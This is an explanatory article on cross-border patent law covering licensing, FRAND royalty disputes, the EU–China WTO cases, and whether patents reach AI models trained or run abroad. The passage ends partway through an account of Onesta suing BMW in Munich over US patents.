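US law requires a company to get a licence before it files a patent application abroad for an invention made in the United States, so that the government can stop sensitive technology from leaving the country. The patent office normally grants the licence soon after the company files its US application. If the office has not responded within six months of that filing, the company can file abroad. A company that files abroad too early can lose its US patent, although the office can forgive an honest error.

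China requires its own security check for inventions made there, including those made by foreign companies, and denies a Chinese patent to anyone who skips it. An AI developer whose engineers in Beijing and San Francisco work on the same invention may therefore need clearance from both countries before filing anywhere.

An applicant can keep a US application unpublished until grant by requesting this on filing and certifying that it has not filed, and will not file, an application for the invention in a country that publishes applications after 18 months. If it later files in such a country, it must tell the US office within 45 days or lose the US application. This option suits a training method better than a lidar, because a foreign patent on a training method would be hard to enforce, while a lidar maker may need patents in the countries where its rivals have factories.

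### What a licence contains

A patent licence is essentially a promise not to sue, and the owner can limit it by territory and field of use. The owner of the braking controller might license one company to use it in trucks throughout Europe and several others to use it in cars worldwide. If the truck licence is exclusive, nobody else, usually including the owner, may use the invention in European trucks. An exclusive licensee pays more and often negotiates a right to sue infringers, which a non-exclusive licensee generally lacks.

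Licences also deal with improvements. If a carmaker patents a better way of estimating grip, the controller's original inventor may not be able to use it. Many licences therefore require licensees to license their improvements back to the original owner. EU competition law is stricter about terms that make the original owner's rights to the improvements exclusive, because they leave the licensee with less reason to innovate.

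The owner can also use the same contract to license secret know-how that the patent leaves out, such as test data and calibration methods. The contract should specify who may see the material and what the carmaker must return or delete when the licence ends. Even after the carmaker deletes model weights, its engineers will still know what they learned from them.

In the United States, a patent owner cannot collect royalties for use of an invention after its patent expires. Stephen Kimble had patented a toy glove that shoots foam string like Spider-Man's web. In a 1997 settlement, Marvel bought the patent for about $500,000 plus 3% of future sales, with no end date. Marvel later discovered a 1964 precedent, *Brulotte v. Thys*, that barred such royalties. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld the precedent 6–3. Critics of the rule argued that lower payments over a longer period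 can suit both sides. Justice Kagan replied that Congress was free to change it.

Companies can easily write licences that avoid the restriction in *Kimble*. A licensee can pay for use during the patent's life in instalments after the patent expires, and a licence for several patents can charge royalties until the last one expires. Kagan also described a licence that charges 5% for a patent and a trade secret together, then 4% for the trade secret alone once the patent has expired. When a licence covers several countries, its patents may expire on different dates. In *C.R. Bard v. Atrium* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld minimum payments that continued after a US patent expired, while a Canadian patent in the same licence remained in force.

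### A car built in Germany and sold in the United States and China

Suppose a carmaker builds 300,000 cars a year in Germany, all with the braking controller. It sells 100,000 there, 120,000 in the United States and 80,000 in China. The inventor's patent claims cover a car that contains the controller, and the two companies have agreed on a royalty of $4 per car.

| Patents in force | Cars covered | Yearly royalty |
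|---|---|---|
| Germany | 300,000 | $1.2 million |
| United States and China | 200,000 | $800,000 |
| United States | 120,000 | $480,000 |
| All three | 300,000 | $1.2 million |

A German patent covers making the car as well as selling it, so it also applies to cars built there for export. The US and Chinese patents cover imports and sales in those countries. An exported car can therefore fall under two patents, and the licence should make clear that the carmaker pays only once per car.

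The US and Chinese patents add nothing to the royalty in this example, but the inventor would be unwise to go without them. If the carmaker moved production to Mexico, the German patent would cover only the 100,000 cars it sells in Germany. Even with production in Germany, the German patent would generally not cover exported cars if it claimed only a method of braking, because those cars brake abroad. If the carmaker refuses to pay, the inventor normally has to sue in each country separately, although the company Onesta tried to enforce German patents against BMW in Texas.

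The two sides could arrive at the $4 by negotiating over profit. If the controller lets the carmaker earn an extra $40 per car, they might agree to give the inventor a tenth of that. They could also express the royalty as 0.01% of the price of a $40,000 car or 0.5% of the price of an $800 braking unit. Both come to $4, but if the carmaker adds a luxury interior that raises the car's price by $10,000, the royalty based on that price rises to $5 even though the controller is no more useful. Rates can also vary by country. At $4 in Germany, $5 in the United States and $2 in China, the yearly total would be $1.16 million, or an average of about $3.87 per car.

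### Velodyne, Ouster and Hesai

Two companies that want to use each other's patents can sign a cross-licence. In August 2019, the American lidar maker Velodyne Lidar (2019) announced patent complaints against two Chinese competitors, Hesai and RoboSense, in a Californian court and at the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports. In July 2020, Velodyne and Hesai announced a long-term worldwide cross-licence for lidar sensors with a 360-degree view. The licence covered both companies' existing and future patents, and they dropped their lawsuits against each other in the United States, Germany and China.

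Ouster, another American lidar maker, merged with Velodyne in February 2023. Two months later it accused Hesai of infringing five Ouster patents, again at the Commission and also in a Delaware court. Hesai argued that the merger bound Ouster to the 2020 agreement, including its promise to arbitrate disputes. Ouster objected in its annual report for 2024 that it had never signed the agreement. According to FreightWaves' *Chinese lidar maker gets US patent infringement claim terminated*, Hesai accused Ouster of trying to escape its legal obligations. The Commission ended its investigation in October 2023 so that arbitrators could decide whether the agreement bound Ouster.

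The arbitrators ruled against Ouster in March 2025, and Ouster dropped the Delaware suit the next month. In their final decision in September, the arbitrators confirmed that a worldwide licence was in force and that Hesai must pay royalties under it. Ouster paid about $6.4 million in fees, according to its annual report for 2025.

Ouster's patents also fared badly at the US patent office, where Hesai challenged all five. In March 2025 the office's board found every challenged claim in three of them unpatentable. It upheld the challenged claims of a fourth and had earlier declined to review the fifth. Ouster appealed the decisions on the three patents, but the companies agreed to end the appeals over two of them, according to the Federal Circuit's *Ouster, Inc. v. Hesai Technology Co., Ltd* (2026). The remaining appeal was awaiting a hearing when Ouster published its report.

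Ouster failed to keep Hesai's lidar out of the United States, but it may be earning substantial income from the licence. It reported $22.8 million in patent and technology royalties for 2025, of which $16.1 million had been on hold until it resolved an uncertainty about a licence. Ouster does not name the customer, but Hesai is a likely candidate because the royalties came from the Asia-Pacific region and the uncertainty ended soon after the arbitrators' final decision.

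Outsiders do not know which clause bound Ouster because the arbitrators' reasoning is confidential. The 2020 announcement mentions only lidars with a 360-degree view, so it is unclear whether the licence covers the forward-facing lidars in many passenger cars. A company that buys a competitor should check whether the competitor's licences extend to the buyer's own patents.

### Avanci and the price of a connected car

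Thousands of patents cover the 5G standard and many companies own them, so a maker of connected cars cannot get all the rights it needs through a cross-licence with one other company. These patents are called standard-essential because anyone who follows the standard must use them. Once carmakers have built 5G into their cars, a patent owner could demand an excessive price. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which helps to write the standard, therefore asks owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, although the promise does not specify a price.

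Avanci runs a patent pool that offers carmakers a single licence. In 2022 it raised the price of its 4G licence from $15 to $20 per vehicle for new licensees. It launched a 5G licence in August 2023 at $32 per vehicle, or $29 for carmakers that signed early. In July 2024 the 5G licence covered around 170,000 patents from about 65 owners, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Tesla, Inc and another (Appellants) v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026).

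At $32 per car, the German carmaker in the example would pay $9.6 million a year for its 300,000 cars. The price is the same for a cheap car and a luxury one. The pool spares the carmaker dozens of negotiations, but Avanci will not sell it a licence that covers only some of the owners' patents or only some countries.

### How a court sets a worldwide royalty

English courts can set the terms of a worldwide licence even though they ordinarily cannot enforce foreign patents. In *Unwired Planet v. Huawei* (2020), Unwired Planet had bought patents from Ericsson and sued Huawei for infringing the British ones. The trial judge found that a reasonable patent owner and phone maker would agree on a worldwide licence, because negotiating country by country would be impractical. He set the terms and let Huawei choose between accepting them and stopping its infringing sales in the United Kingdom.

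The UK Supreme Court upheld this approach. It saw the FRAND promise as part of an international arrangement and noted that companies normally license large portfolios without testing every patent. The judge had ruled only on what a fair licence to the whole portfolio would cost, not on whether the foreign patents were valid. Huawei objected that the United Kingdom accounted for only about 1% of its relevant sales, and that it would have to pay for Chinese patents that a Chinese court might find invalid. The Supreme Court answered that a fair licence could let Huawei challenge those patents and adjust the royalty if it won.

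The threat of an injunction works only if the phone maker must decide whether to accept the royalty before knowing the amount. In 2022 the Court of Appeal held that a manufacturer must commit in advance to the royalty the court will set or face an injunction, according to Managing IP's *Court of Appeal upholds landmark Apple v Optis ruling*.

Setting a royalty is much harder than establishing the power to set one. Judges usually start with licences that other companies have signed. If a similar phone maker paid $30 million for a portfolio and sold 200 million phones, the implied royalty is $0.15 per phone. The judge must then adjust for differences between the deals, such as past sales or a cross-licence that reduced the cash payment. Another method is to estimate a reasonable total royalty for the whole standard and give each owner a share. If that total were $40 per car, an owner with 2%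 of the patents by value would receive $0.80 per car.

The results can differ widely, as they did in a dispute over Optis's patents in Apple's devices. Optis wanted a percentage of the selling price, whereas Apple wanted a fixed sum per device because its products are expensive for reasons unrelated to the patents, according to RPX's *UK Court of Appeal Issues $502M FRAND Judgment in Optis Case*. The trial judge awarded $56.43 million. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal raised this to $502 million, based on $0.15 per device, according to Bristows' *Stop press*. The court also used the parallel US litigation to set a minimum for the worldwide royalty, according to the UK Supreme Court (2026).

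McDermott (2026) reports in *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple* that on 2 December 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously set aside both awards and told the High Court to reassess the royalty. Optis and Apple still do not have a final price after more than seven years of litigation.

### Tesla v. InterDigital and Avanci

Tesla wants an English court to set the price of Avanci's entire 5G licence. It sued Avanci and InterDigital, one of the pool's patent owners, in December 2023, arguing that the price was above a FRAND level. Tesla already had Avanci's 4G licence and a separate 5G licence from Huawei, but had not yet launched a 5G car. ip fray's *Tesla wins UK Supreme Court appeal against InterDigital & Avanci* notes that no court had ever set a FRAND royalty for a whole pool.

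The High Court dismissed the licensing claims in July 2024. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Supreme Court clears the road for platform rate claims*, the court thought the Delaware Court of Chancery would be more suitable because the main companies are incorporated in Delaware and most of the patents are American. The Court of Appeal also ruled against Tesla, with Lord Justice Arnold dissenting.

In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed Tesla's claims to go to trial. Avanci owns none of the patents and has made no FRAND promise, but InterDigital has. The court considered it arguable that an owner's promise still applies when the owner licenses through a pool. It also considered it arguable that only a licence to the whole pool, at a fair price, would satisfy the promise, since Tesla cannot realistically negotiate with every owner. A declaration of the fair price would be useful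 even though Avanci has no duty to offer it.

The court held that English judges could hear the case because it mainly concerned InterDigital's British patents, even if the resulting licence was worldwide. It also accepted expert evidence that the Delaware court would not set a royalty based on foreign patents. InterDigital warned that companies would shop around for the most favourable court. The justices replied that this was inherent in ETSI's system, which leaves worldwide disputes to national courts.

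ip fray calls the decision "reckless judicial imperialism". The objection has some force, because the British patents are a small part of the pool and most of the owners are not parties to the case. However, the court did not order anyone to license at a particular price. The other owners can ask to join the case, and any of them can leave the pool. The trial court still has to decide whether the FRAND promise applies as Tesla argues and, if it does, whether $32 is too much. Every dollar off the price would save a carmaker $1 million for each million cars it sells.

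### The EU's disputes with China

If several countries' courts can set a worldwide royalty, each company has a reason to sue first in the country where it expects the most favourable ruling. A court can protect its case with an anti-suit injunction, which forbids a party from pursuing a case in another country's court. China's Supreme People's Court approved such orders in patent cases in August 2020, with fines of 1 million yuan a day for violations, according to National Law Review's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU's Loss Regarding China's Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025).

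The EU complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in February 2022 that China was preventing European companies from enforcing European patents in European courts. A WTO panel largely rejected this argument, but in July 2025 an appeal arbitrator reversed the panel's main findings. TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, requires members to give patent owners certain exclusive rights. The arbitrator held that a member must also "not frustrate" an owner's ability to exercise the rights it has in another member's territory, as quoted in China IPR's *The WTO's Arbitral Decision on Chinese SEP Practices in DS 611* (2025).

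China has since told the WTO that it has withdrawn the policy, according to The Brussels Times' *WTO ruling favoring EU forces China to end patent lawsuit injunction policy*. The practical change may be small. Rouse's *Chinese SEP Practices Under WTO Challenge* (2025) found no apparent Chinese anti-suit injunctions in these cases after the EU complained, and reports that Chinese courts now set worldwide royalties instead.

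The ruling could matter more elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* suggests that it may also prevent courts in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States from issuing similar injunctions. Syam (2026), in *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance*, worries that countries could use the ruling to challenge legitimate public-interest measures because they affect patents abroad.

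The EU has brought a second complaint, objecting that Chinese courts set worldwide royalties without both parties' consent and so interfere with European courts' authority over European patents, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel*. China blocked the EU's first request for a panel, but WTO rules make approval of a second request practically automatic, as The Express Tribune's *WTO to examine EU complaint over China high-tech patents* explains. The WTO established the panel in March 2026.

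English courts also set worldwide royalties without both parties' consent. ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy to the extent that it ever existed* argues that the EU's concerns about China apply even more strongly to the United Kingdom. One defence of the English approach is that a manufacturer can refuse the licence and stop selling in the United Kingdom, as Huawei could have done. That defence is less convincing in Tesla's case, where the manufacturer brought the claim and the patent owner objects. If the EU wins, patent owners will have a stronger argument that no country's courts should set a worldwide royalty unless both sides agree.

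## Does a patent cover training or running a model in another country?

A US patent on a training method does not cover training done entirely abroad, even if the developer sells access to the model in the United States. A patent on a system that includes the user's device may still cover running the model from a foreign server. Courts developed these rules in cases about email, Windows, drug research and dental aligners, so applying them to AI models often involves some guesswork.

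Suppose a developer trains a model in Iceland, keeps the weights there and sells access to customers in the United States. A competitor owns a valid US patent but no Icelandic one. One claim in the patent covers a method of training a model, and another covers a system in which a user's device sends questions to a server, where a model answers them in a particular way.

### Using a system from across the border

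The leading American case on technology that spans a border is *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005). Research In Motion (RIM) sold BlackBerry devices to Americans, but the emails passed through a relay in Canada. NTP had patented email systems and methods of sending email, and many of its claims required a component that only the relay supplied.

The Federal Circuit held that people use a system in the place where they control it and benefit from it. RIM's American customers did both when they sent and received messages, so the relay's location did not defeat NTP's system claims. The court drew on a 1976 case in which the US government had used a patented navigation system even though one of its three transmitters was in Norway.

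The method claims that required the relay failed. The court held that because a method is a series of acts, it is used in the United States only if every step happens there. It also held that RIM did not sell the methods merely by performing some of their steps for its customers. RIM still paid $612.5 million in 2006 to settle the case.

Under *NTP*, the Icelandic training does not infringe the training claim. The developer would also avoid infringement if it prepared the data in Texas and did the rest in Iceland, as long as the claim included at least one of the steps done in Iceland.

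The system claim is more likely to succeed. A customer in Ohio decides when to ask a question and receives the answer, much like a BlackBerry user. The court in *Centillion v. Qwest* (2011) confirmed that users must "control the system as a whole and obtain benefit from it", as quoted in Finnegan's *Last Month at the Federal Circuit*, but need not operate the supplier's computers themselves. Extending this to an AI model is an inference, though a modest one. The developer could object that its server does nearly all the work, but RIM lost with a similar argument, that its relay was the system's "control point".

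The customer would be the direct infringer, so the patent owner would probably sue the developer for inducing the infringement. A company can induce infringement from abroad, but it is liable only if it knows of the patent and knows that its customers' use infringes it, or deliberately avoids finding out. The owner would have a weaker case if its claim covered only the server, because this server is entirely in Iceland, while BlackBerry's system was partly in the United States.

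Under *NTP*, a U.S. patent might even cover some foreign training. Suppose the patent claims a training system made up of an engineer's terminal and a cluster of processors. Engineers in California who run the Icelandic cluster remotely, for their employer's benefit, arguably use that system in California. This argument stretches the precedent further. The developer could also avoid the problem by having engineers in Iceland run the cluster.

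### The English approach

The England and Wales Court of Appeal reached a similar result on systems in *Menashe Business Mercantile Ltd. & Anor v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2002). Menashe had patented a casino system that connected players' computers to a host computer. The bookmaker William Hill supplied British players with a CD that connected them to a host in Antigua or Curaçao. Under English law, a company can infringe by supplying an essential part of an invention in the United Kingdom if the part is obviously meant to put the invention into effect there.

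William Hill argued that nobody put this invention into effect in the United Kingdom because the host was abroad. Its lawyer accepted that, on this argument, the system would not infringe in any country. The trial judge thought such a result would be "monstrous" and held that an effect in the United Kingdom was enough. Lord Justice Aldous rejected that test, since an effect could be economic or even emotional, but he still ruled against William Hill. He reasoned that British players use the host in the United Kingdom, because they send it instructions and receive its output there, and its location makes no difference to them.

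English judges have been more flexible than American judges about patented methods, asking where the method is, in substance, used. Mondaq's *Infringement by overseas servers revisited* counts two findings of infringement and one of non-infringement in the first three judgments on foreign servers. In *RIM v. Motorola* (2010), a method of operating a message gateway did not infringe because the BlackBerry relay was in Canada. In *Illumina v. Premaitha* (2017), a prenatal DNA test infringed even if the laboratory sent its data abroad for computer analysis.

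By analogy, a British customer who queries the Icelandic model probably uses a claimed system in the United Kingdom. The outcome is less certain for a claim to a method of running the model, because the important computing happens in Iceland, as it did in Canada for BlackBerry. A British patent would almost certainly not cover the training method, because the developer finishes training before any British customer is involved.

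It can also be difficult to find out where a step took place. In a dispute reported on Mondaq, Sky's voice search used a platform hosted in the United Kingdom, a content engine in Ireland and speech recognition by Google. Sky did not know where Google processed any particular request. A patent owner could face the same problem if an AI developer moves requests between data centres.

### Exporting weights from the United States

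Suppose the developer instead trains the model in California and sends the weights to a data centre in Ireland. The training infringes in California if it uses the patented method. It is harder to say whether the US patent's system claim also covers the copies that run in Ireland.

In 1984, Congress made it an infringement in certain circumstances to supply components from the United States for assembly abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court (2007) limited this rule in *Microsoft v. AT&T*. AT&T had patented a device for compressing recorded speech, and a computer with Windows installed could infringe the patent. Microsoft sent master versions of Windows abroad on disks or by encrypted transmission. The Justice Department's *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp* brief explains that foreign manufacturers installed only copies of the master on their computers, never the master itself.

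The Court held that Microsoft had not supplied those copies from the United States, because the manufacturers made them abroad. The Federal Circuit had reasoned that copying software is so easy that sending one master amounts to sending all the copies. The Supreme Court replied that Congress could have covered information or tools for generating components but had not done so. The owner of a patent on a training method cannot rely on the rule either, because the full Federal Circuit held in *Cardiac Pacemakers v. St. Jude* (2009) that the rule does not apply to method claims.

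The Federal Circuit's *Trustees of Columbia University v. Gen Digital Inc* (2026) is a closer precedent for weights. A jury had awarded Columbia $185.1 million over Norton antivirus software, including $94.0 million for sales to foreign customers. Norton's American servers sent the software to servers in other countries, where customers downloaded it.

The court rejected the award for foreign sales. It compared software to a blueprint and said that software cannot infringe this kind of claim until someone stores it on a particular device. The foreign customers' computers made their own copies abroad. Columbia also had a claim to a storage medium containing the software, but the medium in Norton's American server never left the country. The court sent the case back for further proceedings on patent eligibility, so Columbia could still lose the domestic part of the award.

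A court would probably treat weights the same way. Although they are data rather than a conventional program, they also do nothing until a computer loads them, and they are just as easy to copy. If so, the copies in Ireland would not infringe the US system claim unless someone in the United States used them, in which case *NTP* would become relevant again.

The reasoning in *Columbia* also applies when a model is trained abroad and copied in the United States. If the Icelandic developer publishes its weights and an American company downloads them, the company makes a new copy in the United States. That copy could infringe a US claim to a storage medium containing such a model. The developer avoids this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling only access.

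### Importing weights and answers

A 1988 US law makes it an infringement to import a product made abroad by a process patented in the United States. The owner of a patented training method might argue that a model's weights are the product of that method.

The main obstacle is the Federal Circuit's *Bayer AG v. Housey* (2003). Housey had patented methods of screening substances to see whether they inhibit or activate a protein. It argued that Bayer infringed by importing information obtained through these methods and drugs identified with them. The court held that the law covers only physical goods manufactured with the patented process. Ropes & Gray's *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) explains that Housey could not block a drug merely because researchers had discovered it with information from the patented method. The court applied the same rule to emails in *NTP*.

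The model's answers look like information under this rule. Weights are harder to classify because training creates them, whereas Housey's screening only revealed something about a substance that someone then had to manufacture. In *CNET v. Etilize* (2007), a California trial court accepted that an electronic catalogue could be a product under the 1988 law. But the Federal Circuit has insisted on physical goods, so it is doubtful that downloaded weights would qualify.

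The patent owner has a better argument if the weights are imported inside a car. The car is a physical product, but the developer would reply that training made only the numbers stored in it. The law also excludes a product that has become a "trivial and nonessential component" of another product, but weights that control the steering and brakes are hardly trivial.

German law may protect patent holders more broadly. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that video data encoded by a patented method could be a direct product of that method. In 2016 the court refused the same protection for the findings of a genetic test. A model's weights seem closer to the video data, because training gives them a structure that a computer can use directly.

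The US International Trade Commission (ITC) has similar difficulty blocking imports of data. Managing IP's *US ITC* describes how a company in Pakistan made digital models of patients' teeth and sent them to ClearCorrect in the United States, which used them to make dental aligners. The Commission thought it could block the files, but in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) the Federal Circuit disagreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Commission's statute covers "articles", which it read as material things, and pointed out that customs officers cannot intercept an electronic transmission at a port.

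The full court declined to rehear the case in 2016 (Beise, 2016, *USA*). Fues concludes in *AI and Section 337 Investigations* that the Commission generally has no authority over AI software or training data sent electronically. The Commission can still consider excluding cars and other devices that contain a model, because they are physical articles.

### Damages for sales abroad

A patent owner that proves infringement in the United States can sometimes recover damages for losses abroad. In *WesternGeco v. ION* (2018), ION had exported components of a system for surveying the sea floor. Its customers assembled the system abroad and used it to compete with WesternGeco, which lost ten survey contracts. A jury awarded $93.4 million in lost profits. The Supreme Court held that US law allowed damages for the lost foreign contracts because the infringement, supplying the components, took place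 in the United States.

In *Brumfield v. IBG* (2024), the Federal Circuit extended this reasoning to ordinary infringement and to reasonable royalties. The decision displaced a stricter rule from 2013 (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Federal Circuit Reconsiders Extraterritorial Patent Damages*, 2024). The patents concerned software for trading commodity futures. According to Locke Lord (2024), a jury awarded $6.6 million for use in the United States, and counting foreign users' trades would have raised the total above $960 million.

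The patent owner did not get the larger sum. It had to show that infringement in the United States caused the foreign use, and its expert relied on IBG having designed and programmed the software in the United States. But designing software did not infringe these patents, which claimed trading methods and storage media, as A&O Shearman explains. An AI developer whose engineers design a training run in California and carry it out in Iceland could likewise argue that the design work did not infringe.

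Suppose a developer has 5 million subscribers in the United States and 15 million elsewhere, and a reasonable royalty is $0.50 per subscriber a year. The table shows what the patent owner might recover.

| What the owner proves | Subscribers counted | Yearly royalty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used the patented training method, but only in Iceland | None | $0 |
| US subscribers use the patented system, which runs from Iceland | 5 million | $2.5 million |
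| The developer used the patented training method in California, but this did not cause its foreign sales | 5 million | $2.5 million |
| The training in California also caused two-thirds of its foreign sales | 15 million | $7.5 million |

The last row applies *Brumfield* to AI training, but whether it applies there is not settled law. Columbia similarly argued that Norton's master copies in the United States had caused its foreign sales, but the Federal Circuit did not decide the point because Columbia had not presented it to the jury. Clark (2026) asks how courts can reconcile *Brumfield* with the existing law on reasonable royalties.

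A reasonable royalty depends on what the two sides would have agreed to before the infringement began. If the developer could have moved its training to Iceland for an extra $1 million a year, it would have had little reason to agree to $7.5 million, or even $2.5 million. Cheap computing abroad therefore makes a US training patent less valuable, even against a developer that trains in the United States.

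### Drafting claims for a split system

Patent drafters can improve an owner's chances by writing a separate claim for each place where part of the invention operates. In *Menashe*, William Hill's lawyers argued that the patent should have claimed the player's computer and the host computer separately. The trial judge objected that each part of an invention may be old even when the combination is new. This would be a serious problem for a chatbot patent, because a claim to just a phone that sends a question and displays the answer would cover old technology.

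Suppose self-driving cars in the United States record difficult braking situations, a data centre in Iceland retrains the model on those recordings, and the cars download the new weights. A method claim that includes the retraining would fail under *NTP* because that step happens abroad. A patent drafter could instead claim only the steps the car performs: selecting a recording, sending it, receiving new weights and using them to change when it brakes. Those steps must still be new, non-obvious and specific enough to pass the eligibility test.

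The owner should also claim the car itself, including the features of the model that make it brake better. Anyone who imports or drives that car in the United States could then infringe, wherever the training took place. A claim to "a car with a model trained by the following method" is riskier. It is valid in the United States only if the car itself differs from earlier ones, not just the way its model was trained. To show infringement, the owner would also have to prove that the developer used that method.

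For a chatbot that runs abroad, the patent owner's best option is a claim to the whole system, including the user's device. The owner would then generally have to rely on the developer's indirect liability for what customers do. D Young & Co's *Cross-border invention risk management* says indirect infringement is a less attractive basis for suing in the United Kingdom because the owner must prove what the supplier knew.

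None of these claims covers the training method if the developer trains abroad, keeps the weights there and sends only answers to the United States. The owner could fill much of this gap with an Icelandic patent, but might have to enforce it in Iceland. Even then, the developer might split the training between Iceland and another country. D Young & Co warns that patents in several countries may not solve the problem, because most countries require every part of the claim to take place within their borders.

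## Can one country's courts enforce another country's patents?

Courts in the European Union can generally decide whether a company based in their country has infringed another country's patent. US courts have usually refused to hear foreign patent cases. In 2026, a Texas judge ordered a company to stop enforcing US patents in Germany. No country's courts can cancel a patent granted by another country.

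### Whose law, whose court and who can cancel

Suppose a Munich carmaker exports cars with the braking controller to the United States, where the inventor owns a patent. If the inventor sues in Munich, an EU regulation known as Rome II requires the court to apply American patent law, because infringement depends on the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. The US patent does not cover building the cars in Germany, so the inventor can sue only over what happens when they reach the United States.

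The Munich court's own rules of jurisdiction separately determine whether it may hear the case. In the EU, jurisdiction depends mainly on where the defendant is based, not on which country granted the patent.

Only American courts and the US patent office can cancel the patent. But a foreign court may still be able to treat it as invalid in the case before it. The carmaker would then win, and the patent would stay in force against everyone else.

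### Voda v. Cordis

Jan Voda, an Oklahoma doctor, had patented catheters for heart procedures. He sued the American company Cordis in Oklahoma over three US patents, then asked to add claims under related European, British, Canadian, French and German patents. The trial judge allowed this, but the Federal Circuit overturned the decision by two votes to one in *Voda, M.D. v. Cordis Corporation* (2007).

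A US federal court can hear a claim normally outside its power if the claim is closely related to a federal one, but it may also decline. The majority held that the judge should have declined. The Paris Convention treats each country's patents as independent, and the majority found nothing in the convention or later treaties that allows one country's courts to rule on another's patents. It saw no reason for American judges to replace British or German ones, and compared patent infringement to trespass on land, which traditionally only local courts could hear. It also reasoned that a jury might struggle to apply several countries' laws at once, and that no treaty obliged other countries to enforce the result.

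The majority also thought hearing the case could be unfair to Cordis. Under the act of state doctrine, American courts must treat a foreign government's official acts within its own territory as valid. If granting a patent is such an act, Cordis might have had to pay for infringing a patent that a foreign court would have found invalid.

Judge Newman dissented, arguing that American courts regularly apply foreign law and that patents did not deserve an exception. She noted that Cordis supplied the catheters for all five countries, so the court could give Voda a remedy against Cordis itself. That weakens the majority's concern about enforcement, since an American court needs no foreign help to collect damages from an American company. The majority left open whether a federal court could hear foreign patent claims on a different jurisdictional basis, such as its power over disputes between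 citizens of different states or countries.

### Why foreign copyright is easier to enforce

In *Lucasfilm v. Ainsworth* (2011), Lucasfilm sued Andrew Ainsworth in England for infringing US copyright in helmets and armour from *Star Wars*. The Court of Appeal refused to hear the American claim, but the UK Supreme Court held that English courts can try such a claim if they have jurisdiction over the defendant. Copyright normally exists without an official granting it, so an English judge has little reason to question a foreign government's decisions.

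The court did not decide whether English judges can hear foreign patent claims. Lucasfilm had accepted that English judges could not rule on a foreign patent's validity, and the court saw some reason for that, since a patent might cover something sensitive such as weapons. But it rejected the act of state argument from *Voda*, taking the view that an English court can hear a foreign intellectual property claim even if the claim questions an official's decision to grant the right. The defendant could then argue that the patent was invalid, which would remove the unfairness that worried the *Voda* majority.

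### BSH v. Electrolux

BSH, a German appliance maker, had a European patent on a vacuum cleaner that took effect in ten countries, including Sweden, Germany and Türkiye. In February 2020 it sued Electrolux in Sweden, Electrolux's home country, for infringement in all ten. Electrolux replied that the foreign patents were invalid and that Swedish courts therefore had no jurisdiction over them. A Swedish trial court agreed that it lacked jurisdiction. On appeal, the EU's highest court ruled for BSH on jurisdiction in *BSH Hausgeräte GmbH v Electrolux AB* (2025).

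The court started from the general rule that a plaintiff can sue a company in the EU country where the company is domiciled, meaning where it has its registered seat, central administration or principal place of business. An exception reserves disputes about a patent's validity for the courts of the EU country that granted it, even if the defendant raises invalidity only as a defence. The court read this exception narrowly, as covering validity but not infringement, so the defendant's home court keeps the infringement case. Otherwise a defendant could end the case by challenging the patent's validity, which most defendants do.

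The Swedish court can therefore decide whether Electrolux infringed the German patent, but it must leave validity to the German courts, where Electrolux has to bring a separate case. If the Swedish court sees a reasonable chance that the German courts will cancel the patent, it can pause its own case until they decide.

The exception does not protect courts outside the EU, so the Swedish court can generally decide both infringement and validity for the Turkish patent, which gives it more power over that patent than over a German one. It still cannot cancel the Turkish patent, because international law forbids a country to interfere in another's internal affairs. A Swedish finding that the patent is invalid affects only BSH and Electrolux.

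The Lugano Convention lets courts in Switzerland, Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU, keep control over the validity of their own countries' patents. An EU court can also pause or end its case if a related case was already pending in a non-EU country. The table applies these rules to a Swedish company sued in Sweden.

| Country of the patent | Who decides infringement | Who decides an invalidity defence | Who can cancel the patent |
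|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Swedish court | German courts | German courts or the European Patent Office |
| Switzerland | Swedish court | Swiss courts | Swiss authorities |
| Türkiye | Swedish court | Swedish court, with effect only between the parties | Turkish authorities |

An AI developer based in California is not domiciled in the EU, so a patent owner cannot use this rule against it. But if the developer has an Irish subsidiary that sells access to its models across Europe, the owner could sue the subsidiary in Ireland for its own infringements in several countries.

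### How European courts have applied the ruling

The Unified Patent Court hears patent cases for 18 EU countries. In January 2025, before the *BSH* ruling, its Düsseldorf division agreed to hear Fujifilm's claim that Kodak companies based in Germany had infringed a British patent. *BSH* is consistent with that decision but broader, according to Gowling WLG's *EU courts can overreach in foreign patent disputes*.

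*BSH before the UPC and the German courts* (Rüberg, 2026) describes several later cases. The Milan division adopted the *BSH* reasoning in April 2025, and the Paris division accepted jurisdiction over the Spanish, British and Swiss parts of a European patent. In August the Hamburg division granted Dyson an injunction against Dreame that also covered Spain, which is not a UPC member. Before extending their reach to another country, the judges expect the patent owner to give plausible evidence of infringement there.

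National courts have used the ruling too. The Munich Regional Court granted Regeneron and Bayer injunctions covering 22 European countries, according to GreyB's *Cross-border patent litigation* (2025). RPX's *US Patents Asserted in German Court* notes that the orders were against the drugmaker Formycon and extended to countries outside the EU.

After a court bans a product in several countries, one of those countries may cancel its patent. Mondaq's *Landmark CJEU decision extends the options for European cross-border patent infringement disputes* points out that *BSH* does not settle what should happen then. One solution is to make the judgment conditional on the patent surviving, which the Unified Patent Court's rules expressly allow.

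### Onesta takes US patents to Munich

According to RPX's *Judge Albright Orders Onesta IP to Drop German Case over US Patents*, courts used *BSH* only for patents issued within Europe in the first several months after the ruling. Onesta, an American company that owns patents but makes no products, then tried to extend *BSH* to US patents. On 9 October 2025 it sued BMW in Munich over two US patents and one European patent, all on semiconductor technology that originated at the chipmaker AMD. The dispute concerned Qualcomm chips in BMW's infotainment systems.

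BMW builds models such as the i4 in Munich for export to the United States. According to Klos (2026), Onesta argued that its US patents took effect when the cars entered the United States, so BMW should not be allowed to make them for that market. Onesta asked for damages and an injunction.

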